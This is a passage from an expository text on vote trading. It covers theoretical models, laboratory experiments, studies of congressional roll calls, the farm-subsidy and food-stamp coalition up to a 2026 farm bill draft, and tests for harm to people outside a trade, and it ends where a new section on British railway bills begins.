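Buchanan and Tullock blamed majority rule for this, since it lets 51 voters ignore the costs to the other 49 without compensating them. Casella and Macé trace two stronger claims by Tullock through the later literature. The first is that trading leads to the Condorcet winner, the combination of decisions that a majority prefers to every other combination. The second is that trading gets rid of majority cycles, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A.

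### A model of vote trading

To test these claims, theorists needed a precise definition of a trade. In the model that Casella and Macé use, an odd number *N* of voters decide *K* proposals one at a time by majority vote. Voter *i* attaches a value *z*ᵢᵏ to proposal *k* passing, positive if the voter supports it and negative if the voter opposes it. A proposal that fails is worth 0. The voter's utility *u*ᵢ is the sum of *z*ᵢᵏ over the proposals that pass. As in the example of groups A and B, a proposal's value doesn't depend on which others pass.

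Each voter starts with one vote on each proposal. Trading works like a swap of paper ballots, so nobody can break a deal, but voters can trade the ballots they receive. Voters are short-sighted and judge each trade as if the committee would vote immediately afterwards.

Most swaps of this kind would achieve nothing. If a proposal is losing by four votes to one, switching one opposing vote through a trade only narrows the defeat to three to two. A trade can help a voter only if it includes a pivotal vote, meaning one that would change the result if it switched. A trade between two voters must change at least two results, because if it changed only one, the voter who gave up the pivotal vote would lose and get nothing in return.

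Groups A and B needed only different priorities to gain from a trade, because no one else had a say in either issue. In a committee, a voter whose priorities suit a trade may still have nothing to offer, because the votes on the issues they would give up aren't close enough for their vote to change the outcome.

### How good deals can leave everyone worse off

Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed that a series of trades can hurt everyone, including the traders. In the example that Casella and Macé take from them, three voters decide six proposals:

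| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 |

Two of the three voters support each proposal, so all six pass if no one trades votes, and each voter gets 2. But every vote in favour is pivotal, and each pair of voters can agree to a trade.

Voters 2 and 3 trade first. Voter 2 likes X a little and hates Y, while voter 3 likes Y a little and hates X. Voter 2 gives voter 3 a vote on X in exchange for a vote on Y. Voter 3 now has two votes against X, voter 2 has two against Y, and both proposals fail. Each gives up a gain of 2 to avoid a loss of 4. Voter 1, who wanted both proposals, loses 6.

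Voter 1 can recover some of this by trading a vote on W for voter 2's vote on Z, so that both W and Z fail. Voters 1 and 3 then do the same with V and T.

| After | Proposals still passing | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | All six | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Voters 2 and 3 trade on X and Y | W, Z, T, V | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 trade on W and Z | T, V | −2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
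| Voters 1 and 3 trade on T and V | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade raises each trader's payoff by 2 and lowers the third voter's by 6. Every voter takes part in two trades and is left out of one, so each gains 4, loses 6 and ends up 2 worse off than at the start. Refusing to trade wouldn't have helped voter 1, who would have ended up at −4 or lower while the other two traded with each other.

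The result depends on how much the outsider cares. If the proposals worth 3 to someone were worth only 1, the voters would start at −2 each, and the same three trades would bring them all up to 0. This is Buchanan and Tullock's case, in which a majority that hardly cares outvotes someone who cares a lot. The traders behave identically in both versions and gain the same amount from each deal, so their willingness to trade does not show whether the committee as a whole will benefit.

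Riker and Brams thought that occasional trading was probably good for society but that systematic trading was dangerous. In their example, however, even the first trade lowers the total from 6 to 4. Uslaner and Davis (1975) found in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* that the paradox can occur even when the rule is unanimity instead of a majority.

### Why trading doesn't find the majority's favourite

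R. E. Park had already undermined Tullock's first claim in 1967, with an argument that Casella and Macé reproduce. If a combination of decisions includes one that went against the majority's wishes, that majority must prefer the same combination with that one decision reversed, so the original combination can't be the Condorcet winner. Only the combination in which every proposal goes the majority's way can be the Condorcet winner, and the committee gets that combination if nobody trades. Trading can therefore only lead away from the Condorcet winner or back to it.

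Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. In Riker and Brams's example, the result without trading is the only possible Condorcet winner, but a majority (voters 2 and 3) prefers the result of the first trade.

Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, give an example with five voters in which a Condorcet winner exists and trading misses it:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
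|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Proposal B | 1 | 1 | −4 | 4 | −1 |
| Proposal C | −3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Utility if all three pass | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| Utility if only A passes | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

Without trading, proposals A, B and C all pass, which is the Condorcet winner. Voter 2, who strongly opposes A, starts by giving voter 3 a vote on B in exchange for a vote on A. A and B now fail, and voter 2's utility rises from −2 to 4. Voters 4 and 5 respond with a trade that makes both pass again. Voters 1 and 3 then trade on B and C, which both fail, and nobody can make another profitable deal. Only A passes, so voter 2, who made the first deal to defeat A, ends up with a utility of −7. Voters 2, 4 and 5 would all have preferred the original result.

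### When the trading stops

If one trade can provoke another, trading might never end. Casella and Palfrey call a distribution of votes stable when no group of voters can make a trade that benefits all its members. They prove that voters can always reach a stable distribution through some sequence of profitable trades, whatever the number of voters and proposals. If every profitable trade has some chance of happening at each step, trading eventually stops with probability one.

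Their proof uses a score for each voter, calculated by multiplying the votes held on each proposal by how much the voter cares about it and adding the results. In Riker and Brams's example, each trader swaps a vote on a proposal they value at 2 for a vote on one they value at 4, so their score rises by 2. The number of votes is limited, so scores can't rise forever. Trading therefore always stops when only pairs trade and they exchange only the votes needed to change the results.

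Larger groups can trade votes repeatedly and end up where they started. In another of Casella and Palfrey's examples, seven voters decide four proposals. Voters 1 to 4 each have a different favourite proposal worth 2 to them and lose 1 from each of the others, while the remaining three voters like all four. Without trading, all the proposals pass, leaving voters 1 to 4 on −1 each. These four can jointly trade votes so that every proposal fails, which raises each of them to 0. But then voters 1 and 2 can trade again so that their favourites pass, which raises them to 1 and pushes voters 3 and 4 down to −2. When voters 3 and 4 do the same, all four are back at −1. Every trade was a binding swap of ballots, but nobody had promised not to trade again.

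If groups of any size can trade, a stable result must be Pareto optimal, meaning that no Pareto improvement is possible. If everyone preferred another outcome, all the voters could trade together to reach it, so the original result wouldn't have been stable. In Riker and Brams's example, voters trading in pairs get stuck at 0 each, but all three together could swap their ballots back and return to 2 each.

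This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Casella and Macé point out that after the first trade in that example, voters 2 and 3 could trade with each other again, on W and V. The result is Pareto optimal and stable even against a deal among all three voters, but it gives voters 2 and 3 a utility of 5 each and voter 1 a utility of −8. Total utility has fallen from 6 to 2, and voter 1 has nothing left to offer that the others want.

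### Why foresight doesn't help

The voters in these examples don't consider how their trades will affect what others do, so more intelligent traders might avoid the damage. Casella and Macé report an extension of the model in which voters look ahead to the end of the trading. These voters may accept a temporary loss, but they trade only if they prefer the final result to the one they could have had when they traded.

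Foresight makes the Condorcet winner harder to reach. By Park's argument, only the starting outcome can be a Condorcet winner, and farsighted voters start trading only if it leads to an outcome they prefer to that one. Once they begin to trade, they therefore never end up back at the starting outcome, whereas short-sighted voters may return to it by undoing each other's trades. In some cases, farsighted voters also have no stable outcome to aim for, even though short-sighted voters would have reached one.

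The five-voter example also shows the limits of foresight for an individual. Voter 2 would have done better not to provoke the later trades. But voters 1 and 3 could have traded votes on B and C at the start, with the same immediate result for voter 2. Foresight can help voters avoid deals that will backfire on them, but it gives them no reason to avoid deals that harm only other people.

Casella and Macé caution that these results are based on one particular definition of foresight, and that vote trading might look better under other definitions. Their definition is also very demanding, since it requires voters to anticipate whole chains of trades.

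### Packages, and the people who write them

Voters can also trade without exchanging votes. If a single bill contains several proposals, voters have to accept or reject them together, and each may accept the parts they dislike to get the parts they want. Buchanan and Tullock called this implicit logrolling. They were thinking mainly of political parties, which attract voters who care intensely about one policy and put up with the rest.

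Combining projects into a package can benefit every voter, even if each project would fail on its own. Suppose each of three voters has a favourite project worth 5 to them and loses 2 from each of the other two projects. Separately, every project fails by two votes to one. Together they give each voter 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, so all three voters support the package. With *N* voters who each have one project, everyone gains from the full package if the favourite is worth more than *N* − 1 times the loss from someone else's project. Putting the projects in a single bill also means that voters don't have to trust each other to return favours.

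When projects come up one after another, voters can still cooperate if they expect to deal with each other again, since anyone who defects can expect to lose future votes. Reciprocity alone seems less reliable. Casella and Macé describe laboratory studies by Fischbacher and Schudy in which participants approved early projects more often than later ones, and people who could set the order put their own favourites first.

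Whoever writes the packages can do much more than that. Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia studied an agenda setter who wants to pass as many proposals as possible and knows what every voter wants. In their example, which Casella and Macé present, a favourite project is worth 3 and each of the others costs 2. The full package would now leave every voter at −1, and they would all reject it. But the agenda setter can cut each project in half and combine the halves into three bills:

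| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of project 1 and half of project 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Half of project 1 and half of project 3 | +0.5 | −2 | +0.5 |
| Half of project 2 and half of project 3 | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| All three bills | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each bill passes by two votes to one, even though all three voters would have rejected the same bills as a single package. No voter has made a mistake, because each bill was worth supporting for the two who voted for it, whatever happened to the other bills. Câmara and Eguia also show that, for a broad set of preferences, the agenda setter's best plan never leaves a majority of voters better off.

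The harm here comes as much from the agenda setter's aim as from the bundling. With the same information, someone who wanted the voters to do well could have offered the first group its package and left the second group's projects alone. An AI mediator that proposes packages and knows everyone's priorities could cause the same harm as Câmara and Eguia's agenda setter.

### Trading votes in the laboratory

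In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2017) tested the model on 85 Columbia University students, who traded votes in committees of five. Some rounds had two proposals and others had three, and the three-proposal rounds used two different sets of values. The students earned points when a decision went their way and took home $36 on average, including a $10 show-up fee.

The experiment removed most of the obstacles that real negotiators face. Every student could see everyone else's values and votes. To trade, a student offered a vote on one proposal for a vote on another, and anyone in the committee could accept. The computer showed the student who had made the offer what the result would be after that trade, and that student could confirm it or back out. Trading lasted two or three minutes, with ten more seconds after each deal, and then the computer cast everyone's votes according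 to their interests.

In the rounds with two proposals, the prediction was that voters 1 and 3 would make a trade that reversed both decisions, voters 2 and 4 would make another that reversed them back, and trading would then stop. With three proposals, the predicted paths took three or four trades.

The students made 501 trades in 191 committee rounds. By the end, the distribution of votes was stable in 76% of the two-proposal rounds and 64% of the three-proposal rounds, and more than 80% of rounds were at most one trade away from stability. These figures slightly overstate the support for the theory, because even random trades often produce stability by making a close vote less close. But the committees got closer to stability than random trading did in 5,000 simulations. The model also correctly predicted, in all 29 cases, whether voters in a given role would on average end up with more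 or fewer votes on a proposal than they started with.

The individual trades fitted the model much less well. Only 17% to 26% of them, depending on the set of values, immediately improved the result for both traders. More than 40% changed nothing for either trader. The students often seemed to collect votes on the proposals they cared about most, even when they were already winning or the extra vote wasn't enough to win.

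Casella and Palfrey suspect that this was a precaution against later trades by other people. The students did recognise real gains, since they usually stopped trading once no profitable deal remained, even when they could still have collected more votes on their favourite proposals. But much of the trading was probably noise. In a statistical model that sorted trades by the rule that best explained them, 40% to 50% looked random. The students also showed little sign of planning several moves ahead. In the three-proposal rounds, about 4% to 6% of trades left both traders better off by the end of the round, while 12% to 14% led to losses.

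The trading changed surprisingly few decisions. With every set of values, the most common final result was the one the committee would have reached without trading, which was also the Condorcet winner. Extra votes on the winning side made the remaining votes less pivotal, which protected the original decisions.

That was lucky for the committees, because the original decisions also gave them the highest total earnings. For one set of values, the model predicts that skilful traders would have moved the committee to a worse result, so the students earned more as a group by trading less skilfully. They would have lost this advantage with an AI delegate that reliably found profitable trades for its own voter. The experiment can't show how often this would happen elsewhere, since Casella and Palfrey chose the values to test their theory and always included a Condorcet winner.

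### Does vote trading improve welfare?

Examples can show that vote trading may help or harm a group, but not which is more common. Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, tried to estimate how often trades help. In this model, a committee of 11 decides two issues, and two of its members can trade without knowing each other's preferences. A voter who wants an extra vote on issue 1 expects to gain

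2|*u*₁|*p*₁ − 2|*u*₂|*p*₂

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are how much the voter cares about the two issues, *p*₁ is the chance that the extra vote wins issue 1 for the voter, and *p*₂ is the chance that giving up the other vote loses issue 2. The 2s appear because a changed result turns a loss into an equal gain, or the reverse. Jones then adds up the expected effects on all 11 members.

Whether a vote trade raises the group's expected welfare depends heavily on how strongly voters feel. About 24.5% of trades did so when most voters were nearly indifferent, and none did when most felt strongly. Around 95% did in the best case, which was close to the one Buchanan and Tullock had in mind, with about half of the voters strongly opposed on each issue and the rest only mildly in favour. But that figure is for a single pair trading alone. Once everyone in the committee could trade, any one trade was much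 less likely to affect the result, and the gains shrank.

Jones also built a hypothetical committee from Americans' answers to survey questions about government regulation and action on inequality. About 38.5% of trades helped this group, which suggests that a typical trade would do harm. But this percentage doesn't reflect the size of the gains and losses, so a minority of very good trades could still outweigh many slightly bad ones. Jones found that the trades that helped the group were also the ones from which the traders gained most, so voters who traded only when they had a lot to gain would do less harm.

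*Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (Lazrak and Zhang, 2023) reaches a more hopeful result by letting committee members promise each other payments or favours that are due only if the vote goes a certain way. The committee votes on one reform that would raise its members' total welfare. Suppose the reform is worth 10 and 4 to its two supporters and −1, −2 and −3 to its three opponents, so it would normally fail. The supporters can promise the opponents a total of 6 if it passes, which covers the opponents' losses and leaves the supporters with a surplus of 8. If the reform already has a majority, its keenest supporters may need to make promises to the lukewarm ones so that opponents can't win them over.

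Lazrak and Zhang prove that such promises lead to the efficient decision, and that the result is stable even when members can form coalitions of any size. The members must know everyone's preferences, be able to coordinate, keep their promises, and not withdraw a promise without the recipient's consent. If they can withdraw promises freely, there may be no stable result. These conditions are demanding, but they show why ordinary vote trading performs so badly. In Riker and Brams's example, the two traders gain 4 from each deal and the outsider loses 6, so the outsider could have paid them to stop if voters had been able to make payments.

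An ordinary market in which people buy and sell votes for money wouldn't solve the problem. Casella and Macé give the example of a proposal from which Ann would gain 12 and Alex would gain 10, but Bob would lose 30. If Bob paid Ann and Alex 13 each for their votes, all three would be better off than if the proposal passed. But Bob needs only one of their votes to block the proposal, so he has no reason to buy the other, and whoever doesn't sell gets neither the proposal nor a payment. More generally, the value of a vote depends on who holds the others, and Casella and Macé show that an ordinary competitive market for votes has no equilibrium price.

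They conclude that neither trading votes for votes nor buying them for money reliably brings benefits across different situations. They are more optimistic about schemes such as storable votes, in which people shift their own votes from one issue to another without trading with anyone.

This verdict is about vote trading as a general practice, and particular trades can still do a lot of good. Vote trading works best when a few people care intensely, the majority hardly cares and outsiders have little at stake. But the traders have no reason to check how much outsiders have at stake. An AI system that only helped traders find each other would produce more good trades and more harmful ones, and only the traders' own preference for large gains would favour the good ones.

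## What the records of legislatures show about vote trading

Congress records how its members vote but not the trades they make, whereas a computer recorded every trade in Casella and Palfrey's experiment. A member who promises a vote on dairy in return for one on sugar doesn't put the promise in writing, and has good reason to hide it from constituents. Researchers therefore must infer trades from roll calls, the lists of how each member voted. Two members who support each other's bills may have made a deal, but they may also agree about both bills, follow the same party leaders, or trust each other's judgement as friends.

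The final vote on a bill can be an especially misleading guide to vote trading. *Log-Rolling and Economic Interests in the Passage of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff* finds that a party-line vote on the US tariff of 1930 hid a good deal of trading over individual products. Researchers have since developed several ways to find such deals, which provide strong evidence that legislators trade votes but much weaker evidence of how often they do.

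### Votes that a member's district can't explain

One way to look for vote trading is to predict each vote from what is known about a member's district and then examine the votes that the prediction gets wrong. Suppose some city representatives with no farmers in their districts vote for peanut subsidies. If they also support sugar subsidies more than predicted, they may be part of a deal, or they may believe in helping farmers, which the researcher could not measure.

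Stratmann (1992), in *The Effects of Logrolling on Congressional Voting*, used the correlations between these unexplained parts of members' votes to allow for both trades and unmeasured ideology. He applied the method to farm votes in Congress and found vote-trading coalitions on some votes but not others. The results also made him doubt that members' personal ideology mattered much. The method's weakness is that it has to separate trades from ideology without observing either. Anything else that leads the same members to vote for both subsidies, such as a lobby that supports both, could look like a trade.

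*Logrolling in the U.S. Congress* (Stratmann 1995), a follow-up, covered subsidies for cities, labour and farms. It found that trading was widespread, that many Democrats changed their votes because of it, and that the Democratic party helped its members make the deals. But Stratmann deliberately chose votes on which people had already reported trading, so "widespread" describes those votes, not all of Congress's work.

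*Vote trading on farm legislation in the U.S. House* examines legislation from 1985–86 and finds an active coalition between tobacco, sugar, peanut and dairy farmers and representatives of the poor. Wheat, rice and cotton farmers were much less active in it, and feed grain farmers did not take part.

### Returned favours over 40 years

Guerrero and Matter wanted a method that would work without detailed knowledge of particular bills. Their paper, *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016), applies it to more than 9 million votes that members of Congress cast over 40 years.

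Guerrero and Matter started with lopsided roll calls, in which no single vote decides the outcome and members probably vote as they wish. They used these votes to place each member on a single political scale, and then estimated how likely each member was to vote yes on bills decided by five votes or fewer. If a senator with only a 10% chance of voting yes on a close bill did so anyway, that vote counts as a deviation, which may have helped the bill's sponsors and cosponsors. If one of them also deviated to help a bill that the first senator had sponsored, the two may have traded votes.

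Some favours will appear to be returned by chance. To allow for this, Guerrero and Matter calculated *t* = 2*R*/*W*, where *R* is the number of members with at least one returned deviation and *W* is the total number of deviations. They then simulated 10,000 records in which members deviated at random, and took the average value of *t* in these, *t*₀. Their logrolling index is

ℓ = (*t* − *t*₀)/(1 − *t*₀)

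The index is 0 if members return favours no more often than chance predicts. If *t* were 0.10 and chance alone would give 0.08, for example, the index would be 0.02/0.92, or about 0.022. The actual results were in this range or lower:

| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Average logrolling index | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Members who apparently traded | 37% | 31% |
| Bills affected | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| Votes apparently traded | 810 | 4,114 |
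| Share of those votes traded across party lines | 63% | 42% |

The index is significantly above zero in both chambers and higher in the Senate. Guerrero and Matter suggest that six-year terms give senators time to build up trust. The long gaps between matching votes, on average 4.8 years in the Senate and 4.2 in the House, fit this idea, but votes that far apart could also easily be unrelated. Since the index is so close to zero, many of the trades in the table may be coincidences, and Guerrero and Matter acknowledge that they can't tell which ones are real.

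The method also misses a lot of trading, so the small numbers in the table don't show that trading is rare. It covers only close votes, and only members who voted yes when they were expected to vote no, so it can't detect a deal to block a bill. It only partly detects deals between whole groups, and it misses packages entirely, because members who put two programmes into one bill exchange no votes that a researcher could match.

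Apparent trading fell sharply in the most recent Congresses in the data, when polarization was very high. This fits Pelc's view that polarization leaves less room for trade, but trades within parties fell too, even among Republicans when they held a majority. Guerrero and Matter think conflict inside the Republican party after the rise of the Tea Party, its insurgent conservative wing, may partly explain this. The measure would also have fallen if party leaders had moved more deals into large packages, so the decline is only suggestive evidence that polarization stops legislators from trading.

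### Former classmates

In *Logrolling in Congress*, Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini (2023) looked for trades between members of the House who already knew each other. They counted two members as connected if they had graduated from the same school or university within four years of each other. Their data cover five Congresses between 2005 and 2015 and include about 2.5 million individual votes.

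To rule out shared views, they compared different roll calls on the same bill. Suppose most of a member's former classmates vote yes on one roll call but not on another, and the member does the same. A general liking for the bill can't explain that change, although the member and the classmates might still agree about a particular amendment.

Members tended to vote with their classmates. On a standardised scale, the effect of classmates on voting yes was 0.096, compared with 0.696 for party leaders and 0.063 for committee colleagues.

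If this is vote trading, members should follow their classmates mostly on votes they don't care about, since they lose least by trading those away. Battaglini and colleagues treated a vote as important to a member if it fell in the policy area of most of the member's own bills, and as important to the party if its leaders all voted the same way. The classmates' effect was 0.126 when a yes vote was important to neither the member nor the party, and 0.0023 when it was important to both. They therefore conclude that a member may be 55 times more likely to conform in the first case.

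That figure probably greatly exaggerates the difference. A standardised effect shrinks when the situation it describes is rare, even if people behave the same way, and only about 1% of the votes were in a member's main policy area. Comparing a situation that occurs 1% of the time with one that occurs 99% of the time can create a nearly tenfold gap by itself (the square root of 99). On votes where the party had no united position, the measured gap between a member's main area and all other areas was about fourteenfold, so rarity could account for most of it. The roughly tenfold difference made by the party's position is harder to dismiss because both situations were common.

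The study therefore gives good evidence that classmates affect how members vote when party leaders leave them free to choose, but much weaker evidence that members give away the votes they care about least. Members may also be taking advice. For example, a member who knows little about a fisheries amendment and has no instructions from the party might copy a friend who understands it.

Battaglini and colleagues mapped who supported whom in pairs of members, using votes that mattered to only one of the two. When one member supported another, the support was mutual more than 90% of the time. This could reflect an exchange of favours, but like-minded members would also appear to support each other because they would vote together anyway.

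Surprisingly, Battaglini and colleagues found that members who were more central in this network were no better at getting their own bills through Congress. But they were more likely to win promotion, meaning a seat on a powerful committee, a committee chair, a party leadership post, a Senate seat or a job in the executive. This was true both of members who received support and of those who gave it. The researchers suggest that trading votes shows loyalty, which other members later reward.

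If that is right, a trade can benefit two representatives without benefiting the people they represent. But the study can't establish this, because its measure of success only counts bills that members sponsor themselves. If a member traded votes to get a bridge or a subsidy into someone else's bill, the measure would miss that gain.

### Farm subsidies and food stamps

The best-known vote trade in Congress is easier to follow because members have talked about it openly. Representatives of farming districts wanted crop subsidies that few city voters cared about. City representatives wanted food stamps (now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP), which help poor people buy groceries. The two groups could trade votes without accepting each other's view of what government is for.

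The American Interest's *All You Can Eat* (2013) quotes a New York Times report from May 1964 on how President Lyndon Johnson and his agriculture secretary put together a House majority for two bills, one for cotton and wheat subsidies and the other for food stamps. The report describes "a massive display of vote-swapping" between city Democrats and their rural colleagues. In 1973 Congress combined the two programmes in one farm bill, a package that sets farm policy for several years at a time. With both programmes in the same bill, neither side had to trust the other to return a favour.

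| Year | What farm interests got | What supporters of food stamps got |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Cotton and wheat subsidies | A national food stamp programme |
| 1973 | City votes for the farm bill | Food stamps included in the farm bill |
| 2002 and 2008 | Democratic votes for farm programmes | More people eligible for food stamps |
| 2025 | More money for farm support | Cuts to SNAP |
| 2026 (draft deal) | A new five-year farm bill | A two-year delay to one of the cuts |

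Bob Dole, a Republican senator from Kansas who helped build the coalition, told the farm news service Agri-Pulse that it had worked for both sides. According to Agri-Pulse's *Lesson 4 linking farm food programs is crucial to farm bill success*, the coalition also helped protect food stamps in the 1990s, when Newt Gingrich, the Republican House speaker, wanted to replace the programme with fixed grants to the states.

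Ferejohn (1986), in *Logrolling in an Institutional Context*, accepts that city and rural Democrats made explicit deals but argues that calling the result a logroll doesn't explain it. If subsidies and food stamps can pass only through a trade, some majority must prefer a different package. Members who dislike subsidies, for instance, could join city members to pass food stamps alone. This is close to Park's argument that trading can't lead to a new Condorcet winner. A full explanation must also account for why nobody broke up the coalition. Ferejohn points to the chamber's procedural rules, which let one package pass when many others could have beaten it.

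### The split of 2013

In June 2013 the House voted down a farm bill. In *The Future of Farm Bills*, the political scientist Sheingate (2013) blames a breakdown of the old vote trade. Republicans had added food stamp cuts and strict work requirements, which drove away Democrats, while the most conservative Republicans voted no because they thought the cuts were too small. Five years earlier, two-thirds majorities had passed a farm bill over President George W. Bush's veto.

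House leaders then split the package. In July the House passed the farm programmes alone, without a single Democratic vote, and in September it passed a separate bill that would have cut food stamps by about $40 billion over ten years. Sheingate had warned that a split would formally break up the coalition. The 2014 law put the two programmes back together and cut food stamps by about $8 billion.

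The food stamp side apparently had more to gain from keeping the package together. With a Republican majority in the House, farm interests could win there without city votes, but food stamps did much worse on their own. However, Democrats controlled the Senate and the White House in 2013 and could have blocked the House's cuts anyway, so the package was not the only reason the final cuts were smaller.

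### The coalition after the 2025 budget law

The Republican tax and spending law of 2025 changed both sides' fallbacks. Republicans passed it through reconciliation, which lets budget bills through the Senate with a simple majority, so they could spend more on farm support and cut SNAP without offering Democrats anything. In KXEL's *Boozman releases the outline for Farm Bill 2.0 discussion draft* (2026), an outline from John Boozman, the Republican chair of the Senate agriculture committee, describes the next farm bill as building on the farm money already in that law. Farm interests had won much of what they used to trade votes for, like group A when it was already certain to win X.

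But they still wanted changes that the budget law hadn't made, and an ordinary farm bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats had votes to trade.

The House passed its version of the farm bill on 30 April 2026 by 224 votes to 200, with 14 Democrats in favor, according to NOTUS's *The House Passed Its Farm Bill After a Republican Schism*. The Democrats' votes are weak evidence of a trade across issues, because many of the 14 represent farming districts and had reasons to vote yes without a trade. Betty McCollum, a Minnesota Democrat, voted no because the bill kept the SNAP cuts.

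The 2025 law requires states that too often pay SNAP households the wrong amount to start covering part of the cost of benefits. In the Senate, the argument narrowed to how long to delay this requirement. Democrats wanted two years. Boozman offered one year and more money for emergency food aid, and called this the "best and final offer", as Koons (2026) reports in *Why the Farm Bill proposal failed in US Senate Ag committee*. He also reminded Democrats that the existing law would otherwise take effect the following year. They refused. Two Republicans were absent, and the committee rejected the bill by 11 votes to 10.

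They got a better offer by holding out. The committee approved another version in September, and on 6 December the agriculture leaders of both parties in both chambers released a joint draft with the full two-year delay. Higham (2026), in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*, notes that Republicans softened their position after November's midterm elections.

Henderson (2026), in *Farm Bill Deal Delays SNAP Cost Shift to States by Two Years*, reports that the rest of the package would give corn growers year-round sales of petrol with up to 15% ethanol. Pork producers wanted the package to override state rules on how much space farm animals must have, but it would not. The farm side therefore had winners and losers, as it did in the 1980s.

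As of 7 December, both chambers still had to vote on the draft, and Senate leaders were considering attaching it to a government funding bill due that week. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, called the delay "unacceptable", according to Times Republican's *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance* (2026). If the draft becomes law, the old trade that once helped expand food stamps will have survived in a weaker form, since it would only postpone a cut.

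### Did the voters gain?

None of these studies measures whether constituents were better off. To find out whether a city district gained from the farm coalition, a researcher would have to know what food stamps were worth to its residents, what the subsidies cost them in taxes and food prices, and what Congress would have passed without the trade. If Ferejohn is right, that last question has many possible answers. Dole's conclusion that farmers and poor families both benefited is plausible, but he counted only the people who received the money.

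Even for those people, the answer depends on the baseline. The 2025 law would make states pay 5%, 10% or 15% of SNAP benefits if their error rate is 6% or higher, and the national rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025. A state that hands out $2 billion a year in benefits and has to pay 15% would owe $300 million a year, so the two-year delay could save it $600 million. That is a large gain over the law as it stands, both for the state and for residents who might otherwise lose their benefits. But the federal government paid for all benefits under the rules before 2025, so compared with those rules, the state would get two more years of what it already had and then start paying.

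## When a trade harms people outside it

Some of the taxpayers who paid for the farm bill wanted neither crop subsidies nor food stamps. A trade can benefit everyone who agrees to it and still do more harm than good if the people left out lose enough.

### What counts as harm

A trade harms a third party if it leaves them worse off, by their own values, than they would have been without it, and the size of the harm is how much worse off they are. A group can therefore gain from a trade and still end up with less than it had before. If the government was about to cut a group's benefits by $50 and the trade reduces the cut to $30, the group has gained $20 from the trade.

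This definition covers several kinds of loss, which most people would judge very differently. In the township where 51 farmers agree to vote for repairs to each other's roads, a farmer outside the deal pays $51 in tax for roads he never uses, which is an imposed cost. If he was about to form his own coalition, he also loses the repair it would have brought him, but that is only a lost advantage, because nobody owed him the repair. If the township also widens a road across his field without paying him, it violates his property rights.

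A baker who loses customers to a better bakery is worse off, and a ban on causing such losses would rule out most competition. But people disagree about what they are owed. A tariff on sugar keeps shoppers from buying foreign sugar cheaply. Supporters of free trade see this as a cost the government imposes on shoppers, while a protectionist may say shoppers never had any claim to the lower price.

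### Three tests of an acceptable trade

Suppose A gains 30 points from a trade and B gains 20, as they did when they swapped issues X and Y. C takes no part but loses 20 points in one version and 70 in the other.

| Test | C loses 20 | C loses 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody loses | Fails | Fails |
| The winners could compensate the losers | Passes, with 30 to spare | Fails, 20 short |
| Nobody's rights are breached | Depends on what C lost | Depends on what C lost |

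The no-loser test requires a trade to be a Pareto improvement among everyone it affects. This protects C from any loss, but it would block a trade that left C one point worse off and A and B a thousand points better off.

Economists often use the compensation test, or Kaldor–Hicks criterion, instead. Suppose A and B gain 50 points between them. If C loses 20, A and B could repay C in full and still be 30 ahead. If C loses 70, they couldn't repay C even with their entire gain. In that case C could pay A 35 and B 25 to drop the deal, and all three would be better off than if it went ahead. But a group that takes money for dropping harmful deals has a reason to threaten more of them.

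The weakness of this test is that it doesn't require the winners to compensate the losers. A trade that leaves C 20 points worse off passes even if C receives nothing. If A and B do compensate C fully, nobody loses, so the trade also passes the no-loser test.

The rights test doesn't measure how much anyone gains or loses. It allows a trade in which C loses 70 points from lost business, and forbids one that takes C's land even if the land is worth only 20. A reasonable combination would forbid breaches of rights, require the traders to pay for the costs they impose, and usually disregard lost advantages, though even this can be harsh on a town that loses its only factory.

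### Why adding up the gains is disputed

The compensation test assumes that a point means the same to each group. Suppose instead that one of C's points counts for *w* of A's or B's. The trade in which C loses 20 points then passes if *w* is below 2.5 (50 divided by 20), and the trade in which C loses 70 passes if *w* is below about 0.71 (50 divided by 70). Someone who thinks C's concerns matter three times as much as everyone else's will reject both trades, someone who thinks they matter half as much will accept both, and a survey can't determine which of them is right.

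Measuring the gains and losses in money favors rich groups, because they will pay more than poor ones to avoid the same harm. Sacred values make the problem worse. If the test uses the amount C would accept for giving up something sacred, there may be no such amount, and C could then block any trade by declaring its concerns sacred. If the test uses the amount C would pay to protect what it holds sacred, C's income limits that amount, so the sacred values of poor people count for very little.

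People also disagree about whether moral disapproval counts as a loss. Suppose A and B agree to let shops open on Sundays. Members of C don't have to work or shop then, but they think the country is worse for it. Ignoring their loss would be inconsistent with counting Victoria's gain when Paul gives up meat, since she also cares about what someone else does. But if disapproval counts, almost every trade over a contested issue harms someone. The rights test can avoid this problem, because C can regret the change without having a right to prevent it.

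### Railway bills in the British Parliament

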